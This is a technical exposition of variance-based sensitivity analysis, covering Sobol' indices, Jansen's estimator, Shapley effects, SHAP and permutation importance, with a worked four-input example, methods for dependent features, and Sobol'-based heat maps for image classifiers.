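For the four-input model, the constant is 0. The main effect of X1 is the average of 3·x1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4 over the other features, which is 0 for every x1 because X2 averages to 0. The main effect of X2 is also 0 because X1 averages to 0. The main effects of X3 and X4 are x3 and 2·x4. The interaction between X1 and X2 is 3·x1·x2, and all other interactions are 0.

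When the features are independent, every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features. This makes the terms uncorrelated. Two different terms always involve at least one feature that appears in only one of them, and averaging their product over that feature first gives zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances:

Var(f) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + …

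In the example, the interaction has a variance of 9, X3 has 1 and 2·X4 has 4, for a total of 14.

How much of a function counts as interaction depends on the population as well as on the formula. Suppose X2 were +1 in three quarters of cases, so that its mean was 0.5. Increasing X1 would then raise the output on average, giving X1 a main effect of 1.5·x1, with a variance of 2.25. The interaction would shrink to 3·x1·(x2 − 0.5), with a variance of 6.75. The total variance would still be 14. Two hospitals that run the same diagnostic model on different patients can therefore correctly reach different answers about how strongly its features interact.

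### First-order and total indices

The first-order index is the variance of a feature's main effect as a share of the total:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The total index for Xᵢ adds the variances of all terms that contain Xᵢ, including its interactions. This matches the definition above, because only those terms can still vary once every other feature is fixed.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
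| Mean elementary effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean absolute effect | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 2 |
| First-order index | 0 | 0 | 1/14 | 4/14 |
| Total index | 9/14 | 9/14 | 1/14 | 4/14 |

The first-order indices sum to 5/14. The remaining 9/14 is the interaction between X1 and X2. The total indices sum to 23/14 because the interaction counts once for X1 and once for X2. Shapley effects divide the interaction between the two features instead.

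The first-order and total indices agree for X3 and X4, so neither feature takes part in any interaction. For X1 and X2, the gap between the indices means that interactions account for all their influence, though in a larger model it would not show which features interact with each other. An analyst could compute an index for every term, but 20 features have more than a million terms, so most analysts compute only the first-order and total indices.

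### Estimating the indices

For most models nobody can work out these averages by hand, so the analyst estimates them from random samples. The usual design starts with two independent samples of N cases each, arranged as matrices A and B with one row per case and one column per feature. For each feature i, the analyst then builds a third matrix Cᵢ, which is A with column i taken from B, and runs the model on every row of every matrix. A formula that Jansen published in 1999 gives the total index:

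Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) · Σ [f(A) − f(Cᵢ)]² / Var(f)

The sum runs over the N rows. Matching rows of A and Cᵢ agree on every feature except Xᵢ, where they hold independent draws. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, so half of it estimates the variance that Xᵢ produces with everything else fixed. For X1, the two outputs differ by 3·X2 times the difference between the two values of X1. The square of that output difference averages 9 × 2 = 18, half of which is 9, and dividing by 14 gives 9/14.

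The first-order index comes from comparing Cᵢ with B instead:

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − (1/2N) · Σ [f(B) − f(Cᵢ)]² / Var(f)

Matching rows of B and Cᵢ agree only on Xᵢ, so half the mean squared difference between their model outputs is the variance that remains, on average, once Xᵢ is known. For X4 that is 10 out of a total variance of 14, so its first-order index is 4/14.

With d features there are d + 2 matrices of N rows, so the design needs N(d + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, the four-input model needs 6,000 runs. The atmospheric model, with its 56 inputs, would need 58,000, which would take at least 40 days at a minute per run. The 570 runs of the Morris method would take less than ten hours. A trained prediction model is usually much faster than a simulation, but an image classifier with 50,000 pixels as features would still need about 50 million runs.

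Other formulas use the same runs differently. An older one, which *Saltelli Algorithm* sets out for comparison, averages the products of the outputs f(A) and f(Cᵢ) and subtracts the squared mean. Jansen's formula has the advantage of never giving a negative total index and of giving exactly zero for a feature the model ignores. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found it among the most robust estimators available, and *sensobol* (2021), a package for the statistical language R, uses it by default for total indices.

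Estimates of the indices have sampling error whichever formula is used. A feature's true first-order index never exceeds its total index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that the estimated first-order index can exceed the estimated total index under common formulas. This is most likely for features such as X3 and X4, whose two indices are equal. A small gap between the estimates is therefore weak evidence of an interaction.

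### Ranking features and fixing them

The two indices serve different purposes. *Factor prioritisation* means finding the uncertain input most worth measuring, and *factor fixing* means finding inputs that can be held constant without changing the output much. As Campolongo and colleagues explain, the first-order index suits prioritisation because it is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value. The total index suits fixing because it is close to zero only if the input has little effect, either alone or in combination with other inputs.

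Suppose that all four inputs of the example are unknown and a researcher can measure only one. Measuring X4 reduces the expected variance from 14 to 10. Measuring X1 leaves the expected variance at 14, although the actual variance falls to about 5 if X1 turns out to be 0.1 and rises to 41 if it turns out to be 2.

Using the first-order index to decide which inputs to fix would be a mistake, because the index is zero for X1 even though holding X1 at 0 would remove the largest term in the model.

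The first-order index can also lead a researcher who can measure only two inputs to choose the wrong pair. Ranking by this index would select X4 and then X3, which together account for 5/14 of the variance. Measuring X1 and X2 instead would account for 9/14, even though neither accounts for any of it alone. The researcher can avoid this mistake by computing an index for each pair, which includes both main effects and the interaction between the two inputs.

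According to Scholbeck and colleagues, analysts commonly screen the inputs with the Morris method or averaged derivatives, then apply the computationally intensive variance-based methods only to those that remain.

Fixing a feature with a small total index is safe on average, but not for every case. Suppose the four-input model had another feature that equals 1 in one case out of a thousand and then adds 10 to the output. It would account for about 0.7% of the variance, well under a 5% threshold, but for the people it applies to, it would change the prediction by more than two and a half standard deviations. An analyst simplifying the model may accept that, but an explanation of one of those decisions has to include the feature.

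### What variance leaves out

Variance-based indices measure how much a feature matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the output. If the last term of the model were −2·X4 instead of 2·X4, every index would stay the same. To see the direction of an effect, the analyst needs the main effects themselves or the signed mean of the elementary effects.

Variance also describes only one aspect of the output's distribution. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that Sobol' indices measure fluctuation around the mean and are less suitable for studying the median, a quantile or the tail. A bank that wants to know what produces its worst risk scores, for example, is asking about the tail. Scholbeck and colleagues describe one method for such questions, Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst runs the model on random inputs, separates the outputs in the region of interest from the rest, and looks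 for the features that distinguish the two groups. In the four-input model, outputs above 8 come mostly from cases where X1 is far from zero and has the same sign as X2.

Moment-independent measures compare whole distributions. The δ measure, for example, takes the distribution of the output over the population, p(y), and its distribution among cases with a given value of Xᵢ, and computes half the area between the two curves. It then averages this over all the values of Xᵢ:

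δᵢ = ½ · E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

δ is 0 if knowing the feature's value never changes the distribution of the output. X1 has a first-order index of 0 but a positive δ, because its value affects the spread of the output but not the mean, which stays at 0.

For X2, however, δ is exactly 0. X1 is as likely to be positive as negative, so 3·X1 and −3·X1 have the same distribution, and the output has the same distribution whether X2 is +1 or −1. Fixing X2 at +1 would leave the overall spread of outputs unchanged, but it would change half of the individual predictions, by about 4.8 on average. So a measure based on the whole output distribution can be zero for a feature that matters greatly for single cases, whereas the total index for X2 is 9/14.

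### Models trained on observed data

The two-matrix design draws each feature independently, which is reasonable for a simulation whose inputs are separate physical quantities. But features in a prediction model's training data usually depend on each other, so swapping a column between two samples of patients can produce a person two metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms.

Scholbeck and colleagues identify two problems with this. The model's output for unrealistic inputs, like its gradients far from the training data, reflects nothing it learned. The terms of the decomposition also become correlated when features depend on each other, so the variance no longer divides into separate contributions. They acknowledge the counter-argument that outputs for unrealistic inputs still accurately describe the model, but question the value of explaining a model where it doesn't represent anything real.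 That value depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults may well want to know how a model responds to strange inputs, but an index meant to describe how the model treats real patients should not depend on patients who cannot exist. As one remedy, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing derivatives or elementary effects only where the training data are dense.

Sometimes the analyst has only a table of past inputs and outputs and can't choose new inputs. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review from investment valuation, notes that the most widely used estimators can't work with such data unless the inputs follow the design those estimators require.

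Rank-based estimators avoid the design and use one ordinary sample for every feature. The analyst sorts the cases by Xᵢ and multiplies each case's output by the output of the next case in the order. Neighbours have nearly the same value of Xᵢ but are otherwise unrelated, so the average product reflects only what Xᵢ explains. Subtracting the squared mean of the output from this average and dividing by the output's variance estimates the first-order index. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proves that the estimate converges to the true index and derives the distribution of its error in large samples.

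Another approach is to train a model on the data and analyse the model. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, traces a feature's partial dependence curve by averaging the trained model's predictions at each of about 100 values of the feature. The variance of the curve divided by the variance of the predictions estimates the first-order index. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the true value if the features are independent and the trained model converges to the true relationship.

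How well this works with limited data depends on the model. Vannucci trained three kinds of model on 1,000 cases from the Ishigami function, a standard test whose three features have exact indices of 0.31, 0.44 and 0. A neural network gave 0.32, 0.46 and 0.00 on average, and boosted trees were also close. A random forest gave 0.43, 0.38 and 0.01. Vannucci reports that all three models recovered the correct ranking, but the random forest's figures reverse the order of the first two features.

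With dependent features, the estimated indices can exceed 1. In one simulation, six variables influenced a seventh, and the outcome depended only on the seventh, apart from noise. The seventh variable's index averaged 1.09 for the neural network. Vannucci attributes values above 1 to the dependence between features, which can have this effect. For example, if X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the main effect of X1 on the function X1 − X2 has a variance of 1, but the output has a variance of only 0.2, so the index is 5. In Vannucci's simulation, however, the exact index is 1, so the excess must be estimation error. The index was 0.65 for the random forest, probably because the forest used the other six variables as partial substitutes for the seventh.

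Both the rank-based estimator and Vannucci's first-order estimator miss pure interactions. On data from the four-input model, they would correctly give 0 for X1 and X2, and an analyst who relied on them alone would discard the two most influential features. Vannucci's second index partly solves this problem. It is computed by retraining the model on many random subsets of the features and measuring how much the prediction error changes when a given feature is added or removed. The third input of the Ishigami function acts only through an interaction, and its value on this index was about 0.2 with both random forests and boosted trees. However, the index measures how useful a feature is for learning to predict the outcome, not how any one trained model uses it.

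Vannucci also applied the methods to a health survey, predicting the systolic blood pressure of 4,178 people from eight features. Age ranked first with every model, but its first-order index was 0.64 with the random forest, 0.57 with the neural network and 0.40 with boosted trees. Repeating the analysis on different random splits of the data changed each figure by only about 0.03. The choice of model affected the index far more than the choice of training cases, and an analyst who trained only one model would not have noticed this difference.

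## How common explanation methods measure sensitivity

The decomposition of the four-input model has three non-zero terms: 3·x1·x2, x3 and 2·x4. Sobol' indices measure the share of the output variance that these terms contribute. SHAP values, Shapley effects and permutation importance also depend on these terms, but differ in how they remove a feature, what they measure after removing it and how they treat interactions.

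### Masking, measuring and sharing

Fumagalli and colleagues describe a feature's score as the result of three steps. These resemble the three decisions Covert and colleagues identified, but here each option corresponds to a particular way of adding up the terms of the decomposition.

The first step is masking, which means removing a feature's information. A trained model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst can't simply leave one out. Suppose the analyst keeps the features in a set S at their values in case x and masks the rest. There are three common ways to obtain a prediction F_S(x) from what remains:

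- *Baseline masking* replaces each masked feature with one fixed value, such as its mean.
- *Marginal masking* draws the masked features from the whole population, whatever the values of the kept features, and averages the predictions.
- *Conditional masking* draws the masked features only from cases that share the kept values, and averages the predictions.

For example, a model might predict the price of a flat from its floor area and number of rooms. For a 30-square-metre flat, baseline masking might replace the number of rooms with three. Marginal masking uses the room counts of all homes in the data, including those with eight rooms. Conditional masking uses only the room counts of other 30-square-metre flats, most of which have one or two rooms.

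If the features are independent, marginal and conditional masking give the same result, because the kept values carry no information about the masked ones. In the four-input model, baseline masking at the mean also gives this result, because the model is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

In the second step, the analyst chooses a quantity v(S) to compute from the masked predictions. It can be the prediction F_S(x) for one case, the variance of F_S over the population, or the expected error of F_S, negated so that a higher value is better.

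The third step determines how much of each interaction a feature receives:

- It receives none if its score is v({i}) − v(∅), the change from revealing feature i before all the others.
- It receives all of it if its score is v(all) − v(all except i), the change from revealing feature i after all the others.
- It receives a share if its score is the Shapley value, the average change over all orders.

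For x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2), revealing X1 first changes nothing, because 3·0.1·X2 averages to zero while X2 is masked. Revealing X1 last raises the prediction by 0.3, and the Shapley value of X1 is 0.15.

The table shows how common methods fit into this framework and gives their scores for the four-input model. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline and records the change in the prediction. For the last two rows, we assume that the model has learned the true relationship exactly.

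| Quantity explained | Interactions | Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x | None | Main effects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Prediction at x | A share | SHAP values | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Prediction at x | All | Occlusion, zero baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Output variance | None | First-order Sobol' index | 0 | 0 | 1/14 | 4/14 |
| Output variance | A share | Shapley effects | 4.5/14 | 4.5/14 | 1/14 | 4/14 |
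| Output variance | All | Total Sobol' index | 9/14 | 9/14 | 1/14 | 4/14 |
| Squared error | A share | SAGE | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Squared error | All | Permutation importance | 18 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

The treatment of interactions can reverse a score's sign. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model trained on film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model rated it 0.81 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Revealing the word "but" before the other words lowered the rating, while revealing it after them raised the rating. Its Shapley value was also positive. The word had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which the score from revealing it first leaves out.

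Fumagalli and colleagues also advise practitioners to decide whether they want scores for single features, for groups of features or for the interactions themselves. Scoring X1 and X2 as a group removes the need to divide their interaction between them. The pair contributes 0.3 to the prediction at x whether the analyst reveals it first or last, because no term links it to X3 or X4.

### SHAP values as an equal division

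With independent features, the masked prediction F_S(x) is the sum of all terms whose features lie entirely in S. As the analyst reveals features one by one, each term enters the sum when the last of its features appears. In a random order, each of a term's k features is equally likely to be that last one, so each receives the whole term in 1/k of the orders. Averaging over all orders gives feature i the SHAP value

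φᵢ(x) = Σ f_S(x) / |S|

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. A main effect goes entirely to its own feature, a two-way interaction splits into halves, and a three-way interaction splits into thirds.

At x, the interaction term is 3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, so X1 and X2 receive 0.15 each. X3 receives its main effect of 1, and X4 receives 0.4. The four values sum to 1.7, which is the prediction minus the population average of 0.

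*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) derives this formula and points out that sensitivity analysts already knew its counterpart for variances. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) shows that the equal division also holds for dependent features if the analyst uses marginal masking to compute both the terms and the SHAP values.

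Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the same four numbers in an earlier section. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because every term is a product of distinct features. For the function x1²·x2, integrated gradients assigns two thirds of the output to x1, because the output depends more steeply on x1 along the path. Shapley values with the same baseline assign half to each feature, because the output stays at zero until both are present.

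A feature's SHAP value adds its main effect to its share of any interactions, so these can cancel out. Hiabu and colleagues consider the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is 0. They call this misleading and conclude that when features are correlated, local explanations cannot be meaningful unless they list every interaction.

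That conclusion seems too strong, since the zero is correct as a net contribution. But the problem they identify also occurs without correlation. If the two features were independent, x1 would still have a SHAP value of 0 whenever x2 is −1. Anyone who reads a SHAP value of zero as "this feature made no difference" could be wrong whether or not the features are correlated.

An exact Shapley value requires v(S) for every set of features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, while the score for revealing a feature first or last requires only two sets. The standard SHAP software therefore samples the sets, starting with those that contain one feature and those that omit one. Herren and colleagues show, with six features, that these sets are enough to divide interactions correctly if none involves more than two features. A feature's Shapley value is then the average of its scores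 when revealed first and last. For X1 at x, that is (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects use the same rule to split the output variance among the features. With independent features, each term's variance replaces its value in the formula, and dividing the results by the total variance turns them into shares. Of the total variance of 14, X1 and X2 each receive 4.5 (half of the interaction's 9), X3 receives 1 and X4 receives 4. The Shapley effects sum to 1, whereas the first-order indices sum to 5/14 and the total indices sum to 23/14.

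Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that a feature's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices when the features are independent. They trace the idea to a 1980 measure for linear regression, which adds the predictors in every possible order and averages the improvement in fit when each one is added.

The drawback of making Shapley effects add up to 1 is that they don't predict the result of any single action. Measuring X1 would remove none of the variance on average, and holding it at 0 would remove 9/14, but its Shapley effect is 4.5/14. Shapley effects are therefore suited to dividing credit, not to deciding which input to measure or fix.

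### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

Suppose that the outcome is Y = f(X) + ε, where ε is noise unrelated to the features, and that the model has learned f exactly. Before shuffling, the expected squared error is E[ε²]. Let X′ be a case after the analyst has shuffled feature i. The error is now f(X) − f(X′) + ε, and because the noise is unrelated to the difference in outputs, its expected square is E[(f(X) − f(X′))²] + E[ε²]. The increase is

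importance of i = E[(f(X) − f(X′))²]

X and X′ agree on every feature except i. If the features are independent, f(X) and f(X′) are therefore two independent draws of the output with everything else fixed. As in Jansen's estimator of the total index, the squared difference between two such draws averages twice their variance, so

importance of i = 2 · E[Var(f | all features except Xᵢ)] = 2 · Tᵢ · Var(f)

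This is twice the total index multiplied by the output variance. For X1 it is 2 × (9/14) × 14 = 18.

The factor of 2 arises because shuffling inserts one random value at a time. Shuffling many times and averaging the predictions before computing the error would give an increase of only 9 for X1. Fumagalli and colleagues' definition also gives 9 for squared error, since it uses averaged predictions.

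Both versions occur in practice. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, compared the main software packages for random forests. With independent features and enough data, the versions in scikit-learn and ranger converge to twice the unnormalised total index. One option in randomForestSRC averages the predictions on shuffled data over many trees before computing the error, and it converges to the index itself. The rankings agree in the limit, but raw scores from different packages are not comparable.

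The match with the total index also depends on the model being right. If the outcome did not depend on X3 but the model still included it, shuffling X3 would leave the expected error unchanged, so its permutation importance would be 0. Its total index would still be 1/14.

### Dependence between features

When features depend on each other, the choice of masking matters much more. Marginal masking ignores this dependence, so it runs the model on unrealistic inputs, such as the 30-square-metre flat with eight rooms, as the two-matrix design for Sobol' indices does. Two models can agree on every realistic case and still receive different SHAP values because they differ on unrealistic ones. Hiabu and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration that this can be exploited to hide a model's reliance on protected features.

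Conditional masking keeps to realistic inputs, but, as in the gene-expression experiment, it can credit a feature that the model does not use. Owen and Prieur give the example f = X1, where the population also has a second feature X2. If both are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, X2 alone explains 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance of f, but it explains nothing more once X1 is known. Averaging 0.81 and 0 over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives X2 a Shapley effect of 0.405 and leaves X1 with 0.595, whereas marginal masking would attribute all of the variance to X1.

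Owen and Prieur consider results of this kind reasonable. If two features determine each other exactly, the output can be written in terms of either one, and conditional masking always gives them equal shares. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula includes ethnicity needs marginal masking, because conditional masking could credit ethnicity even if the formula contains only postcodes. But if the auditor suspects that postcodes stand in for ethnicity, the credit conditional masking gives ethnicity is useful evidence.

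The scores of features that the model does use can change just as much. Herren and colleagues computed Shapley values for the linear function −2·X1 + 1.5·X2 + 0.5·X3 at the point (1, 1, 1), where every feature had a population mean of 0:

| Masked values come from | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Strongly correlated features, conditional masking | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
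| Independent features centred on the case itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising X2 by 1 always raises this function by 1.5, but X2 scores about zero in the second row. In that population, X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, so a high X2 usually comes with a high X1, which lowers the output and almost cancels X2's own effect. In the third row, the reference population's average prediction equals the prediction for the case, so there is no difference to explain.

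Conditional masking also makes the treatment of interactions matter more, because redundant features score differently when revealed first than when revealed last. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a model with four features, one of them unused, and raised all the correlations to 0.9. All four features received equally high scores when revealed first, but each received a low score when revealed last, because the other three already supplied nearly all the information.

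Every version above satisfies Shapley's formula. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that this unique formula can be applied to a model in different ways, since methods differ in how they use the model, the training data and the case. A report of SHAP values is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the masking.

Dependence complicates permutation importance as well. Bénard and colleagues show that the version in scikit-learn then converges to a sum of three parts. For f = X1 with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, the parts for X1 are:

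- 0.19, the variance that a model retrained without X1 could no longer explain
- 1, the variance due to X1 when the dependence is ignored
- 0.81, a term that grows with dependence and, according to Bénard and colleagues, has no clear interpretation

The sum is 2, the same as if the features were independent. An analyst who used it to decide which features to collect would greatly overestimate how much dropping X1 would hurt predictions, because X2 could replace most of it. Someone who wants to know which features the trained model relies on may find 2 appropriate. Bénard and colleagues propose a version for random forests that estimates only the first part. Their method ignores the splits on one feature and recomputes each tree's predictions from the training data, which is much faster than retraining the forest.

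### A decomposition for dependent features

The decomposition itself must be modified when features are dependent. Take f = X1 + X2 with the same correlation of 0.9. Since X2 averages 0.9·x1 when X1 = x1, the usual formula gives main effects of 1.9·x1 and 1.9·x2. Their sum is 1.9 times the output, so the formula adds an interaction term of −0.9·(x1 + x2), even though the function has no interaction. The variances of the three terms sum to about 10.3, while the output's variance is 3.8.

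For this reason, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that Sobol' indices of dependent inputs are no longer percentages of explained variance, although analysts can still estimate them. Shapley effects avoid this problem because they don't need the decomposition. They require only the variance that each set of features explains, which never decreases when a feature is added to the set. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that Shapley effects are therefore never negative and sum to one, even for dependent inputs.

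The generalised decomposition instead defines the terms differently, requiring each one to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For instance, an interaction between X1 and X2 cannot contain anything that a function of X1 alone or X2 alone could express. For X1 + X2, the terms are then x1 and x2, with no interaction.

By the 1990s, statisticians had shown that such a decomposition exists and is unique under suitable conditions, but they had no explicit description of its terms for continuous features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. It builds each term from simple functions. Each function is a product of polynomials, one for each feature in the term, divided by the joint probability density of those features. Each polynomial averages to zero over its feature's range. When one computes the correlation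 between a term and another that uses only some of its features, the density in the average cancels the density in the denominator. The polynomial of any feature missing from the smaller subset then averages to zero, so the correlation is zero. An analyst can find the decomposition by using least squares to estimate the coefficients of these functions from the model's outputs on observed cases.

This method avoids both problems from the previous section. It doesn't run the model on artificial inputs, and it gives no terms to a feature that the model ignores. In a test with three dependent features, the estimated effect of the one irrelevant feature was close to zero.

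The method can do this only because it assumes that every combination of feature values within a bounded range has a probability density above some positive minimum. With enough data, observed cases then cover the whole range, including the combinations that marginal masking would have to create artificially. The assumption fails if some combinations never occur, as with the tiny flat with eight rooms. It also fails if one feature determines another, and then no method could distinguish f = X1 from f = X2 using realistic cases alone.

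Ferrere and colleagues also tested a simple version of the method on six real datasets, with 21 trained models in total. Main effects, with pairwise interactions added for about half of the models, reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. The researchers have not yet analysed how accurate the estimated terms are when data are limited.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't divide the variance cleanly between correlated features. In the example X1 + X2, each term has a variance of 1, and the remaining 1.8 of the output's variance of 3.8 comes from the correlation between them. That 1.8 belongs to neither feature alone, and any rule for dividing it, including Shapley's, is a convention.

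### Is interpretability a form of sensitivity analysis?

The overlap between the two fields led Scholbeck and colleagues to argue that interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe the process as a chain of functions, in which one function turns data and training settings into a model and another turns the model and further settings into an explanation. In their view, every interpretation method measures how the output of some function in the chain responds to one of its inputs. This description covers more than feature scores. For example, researchers have used functional ANOVA to find which training settings most affect a model's error.

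Much of their evidence consists of ideas that machine learning researchers developed again or adopted without knowing their origin:

- In 2001, more than fifty years after Hoeffding's decomposition, Friedman introduced the partial dependence curve, which for independent features is the main effect plus a constant.
- Varying one input at a time is an old technique in sensitivity analysis. Machine learning researchers use a strikingly similar procedure, ablation analysis, to compare training settings.
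- Grouping inputs has been an important topic in sensitivity analysis for decades, but only recently became one in work on feature importance.

Permutation importance also measures sensitivity. Breiman published it two years after Jansen's estimator, and Bénard and colleagues credit Gregorutti with first linking permutation importance to sensitivity analysis in 2015.

In the earlier *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) classify many explanation methods as analyses of "model sensitivity" but warn readers not to confuse this with the field of sensitivity analysis, which studies the uncertainty of outputs. They acknowledge that the two fields share some methods, such as Shapley values, but note that they differ in other methods and in how they handle input distributions. Casalicchio and Bischl later co-wrote the position paper with Scholbeck.

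The difference in aims depends largely on how sensitivity analysis is defined. A SHAP explanation of one prediction counts as sensitivity analysis only under the broader definition, which does not require uncertainty. That definition fits the arithmetic better, since the SHAP values and Sobol' indices of the four-input model are calculated from the same three terms.

The difference in input distributions is more substantial, because the features of a prediction model are rarely independent. Bénard and colleagues say this is why work on variable importance in machine learning rarely mentioned sensitivity analysis, which until recently concentrated on independent inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues expect sensitivity analysis to benefit from the solutions machine learning researchers have developed. Owen and Prieur, and Ferrere and colleagues, have narrowed the gap, but the standard designs for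 estimating Sobol' indices still assume independent inputs.

*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) calls sensitivity analysis a technique of explainable AI, rather than the reverse. Saves and colleagues regard the two as complementary tools for different questions and use both on the same engineering models.

Herren and colleagues find the connection illuminating but doubt that it has obvious practical consequences, because the two fields face different constraints. A physical simulation may have few inputs but take hours per run, so analysts have developed ways to reduce the number of runs, such as replacing the simulation with a fast approximation. A prediction model usually runs instantly but may have thousands of features, so the difficulty is the number of possible feature sets. They also argue that the connection shows that no one can establish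 which Shapley values are right, because the distribution that supplies the masked values is part of what a Shapley value measures.

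## Global methods applied around one input

A Sobol' index describes a whole model only because the analyst draws the inputs from a whole population. The formulas work for any distribution of independent inputs. If the analyst instead uses such a distribution to make altered copies of one case, the index explains the prediction for that case.

For example, take x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2) in the four-input model and multiply each value by its own random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 1 keeps the value and a multiplier of 0 removes it. The output becomes

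0.3·m1·m2 + m3 + 0.4·m4

where m1 to m4 are the multipliers. The total indices are very different from those for the population:

| Total index | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the population | 64% | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| Over altered copies of x | 2% | 2% | 82% | 13% |

X1 and X2 dominate the model as a whole because X1 is often far from 0. In this case X1 is only 0.1, so the product of X1 and X2 contributes little.

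### Sobol' attribution for images

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used this idea to explain image classifiers. Treating every pixel as a feature would take millions of runs, so they divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid and treat the 121 regions as the features. The method then follows the two-matrix design for Sobol' indices:

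1. Draw two sets of 32 random masks. Each mask holds 121 numbers between 0 and 1, one per region. The numbers come from a sequence that covers the range more evenly than independent random draws.
2. For each region, make a further set of 32 masks that takes that region's numbers from the second set and the rest from the first.
3. Enlarge each mask to the size of the image and apply it. A region with the number 1 stays as it is, a region with 0 turns into a plain baseline colour such as black, and numbers in between fade it.
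4. Run the classifier on every altered image and record its score for the class to be explained.
5. Compute each region's total index with Jansen's formula, and smooth the 121 indices into a heat map.

There are 123 sets of 32 masks, so one explanation takes 3,936 runs.

In an image, a large gap between a region's first-order and total indices means the region's effect depends on what else is visible. For example, hiding either one eye or the mouth of a face may barely lower the score, while hiding both lowers it a lot. In one example from Fel and colleagues, a cat's eyes matter on their own, but the tips of a lynx's ears matter only if an eye is also visible.

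The size of the gap also depends on how strongly the masks alter the image. In the four-input model, the interaction with X2 accounts for all of X1's total index over the population, a quarter of it when the multipliers range from 0 to 1, and less than 0.1% when they range from 0.9 to 1. Close enough to any one case, a smooth function is almost linear and interactions disappear. A heat map of total indices therefore describes heavily masked versions of the image, with half of the content missing on average, rather than small changes to it.

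### How well the heat maps performed

Fel and colleagues tested the maps mainly with a deletion test. It replaces pixels with grey, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the classifier's score. A lower result is better because it means that the score fell quickly. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet50V2, the results were:

| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Total Sobol' indices | 0.121 |
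| Integrated gradients | 0.123 |
| RISE | 0.127 |
| First-order Sobol' indices | 0.170 |
| Random order | 0.235 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0.350 |

RISE, then the leading method that needs only the model's outputs, averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the score it produces. It used 8,000 runs, about twice as many as the Sobol' method. With only 492 runs, the Sobol' method still scored 0.151. Integrated gradients did slightly better than the Sobol' method on the other three networks tested, but it needs the network's gradients.

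The difference between the first-order and total indices is good evidence that interactions between regions matter to these classifiers. The test is less neutral as a comparison with gradient methods, because it measures the effect of masking, which the Sobol' method also estimates.

Sobol' indices have no sign, so a region that counts against the class can have as high an index as one that supports it. This is a problem in photographs of several objects, where masking a competing object can cause the most variance. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a variant that makes an index positive if hiding only that region lowers the class score, and negative if hiding it raises the score.

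On film reviews, simple occlusion beat both the signed and the unsigned indices. With the language model BERT, removing words in the order given by occlusion produced a deletion score of 0.531 (lower is better), against 0.598 for the signed indices and 0.662 for the unsigned ones. The masks used to compute the indices removed half of the words on average, often including the few that decided the rating. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words at a time, their method reached 0.527. The distribution of altered copies mattered more here than the choice of index.

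### Newer variants

The varied inputs can also be properties of the whole image. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) randomly changed the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph of a weld. They wanted to know how changes in a factory's lighting or camera position would affect a classifier that detects welding defects.

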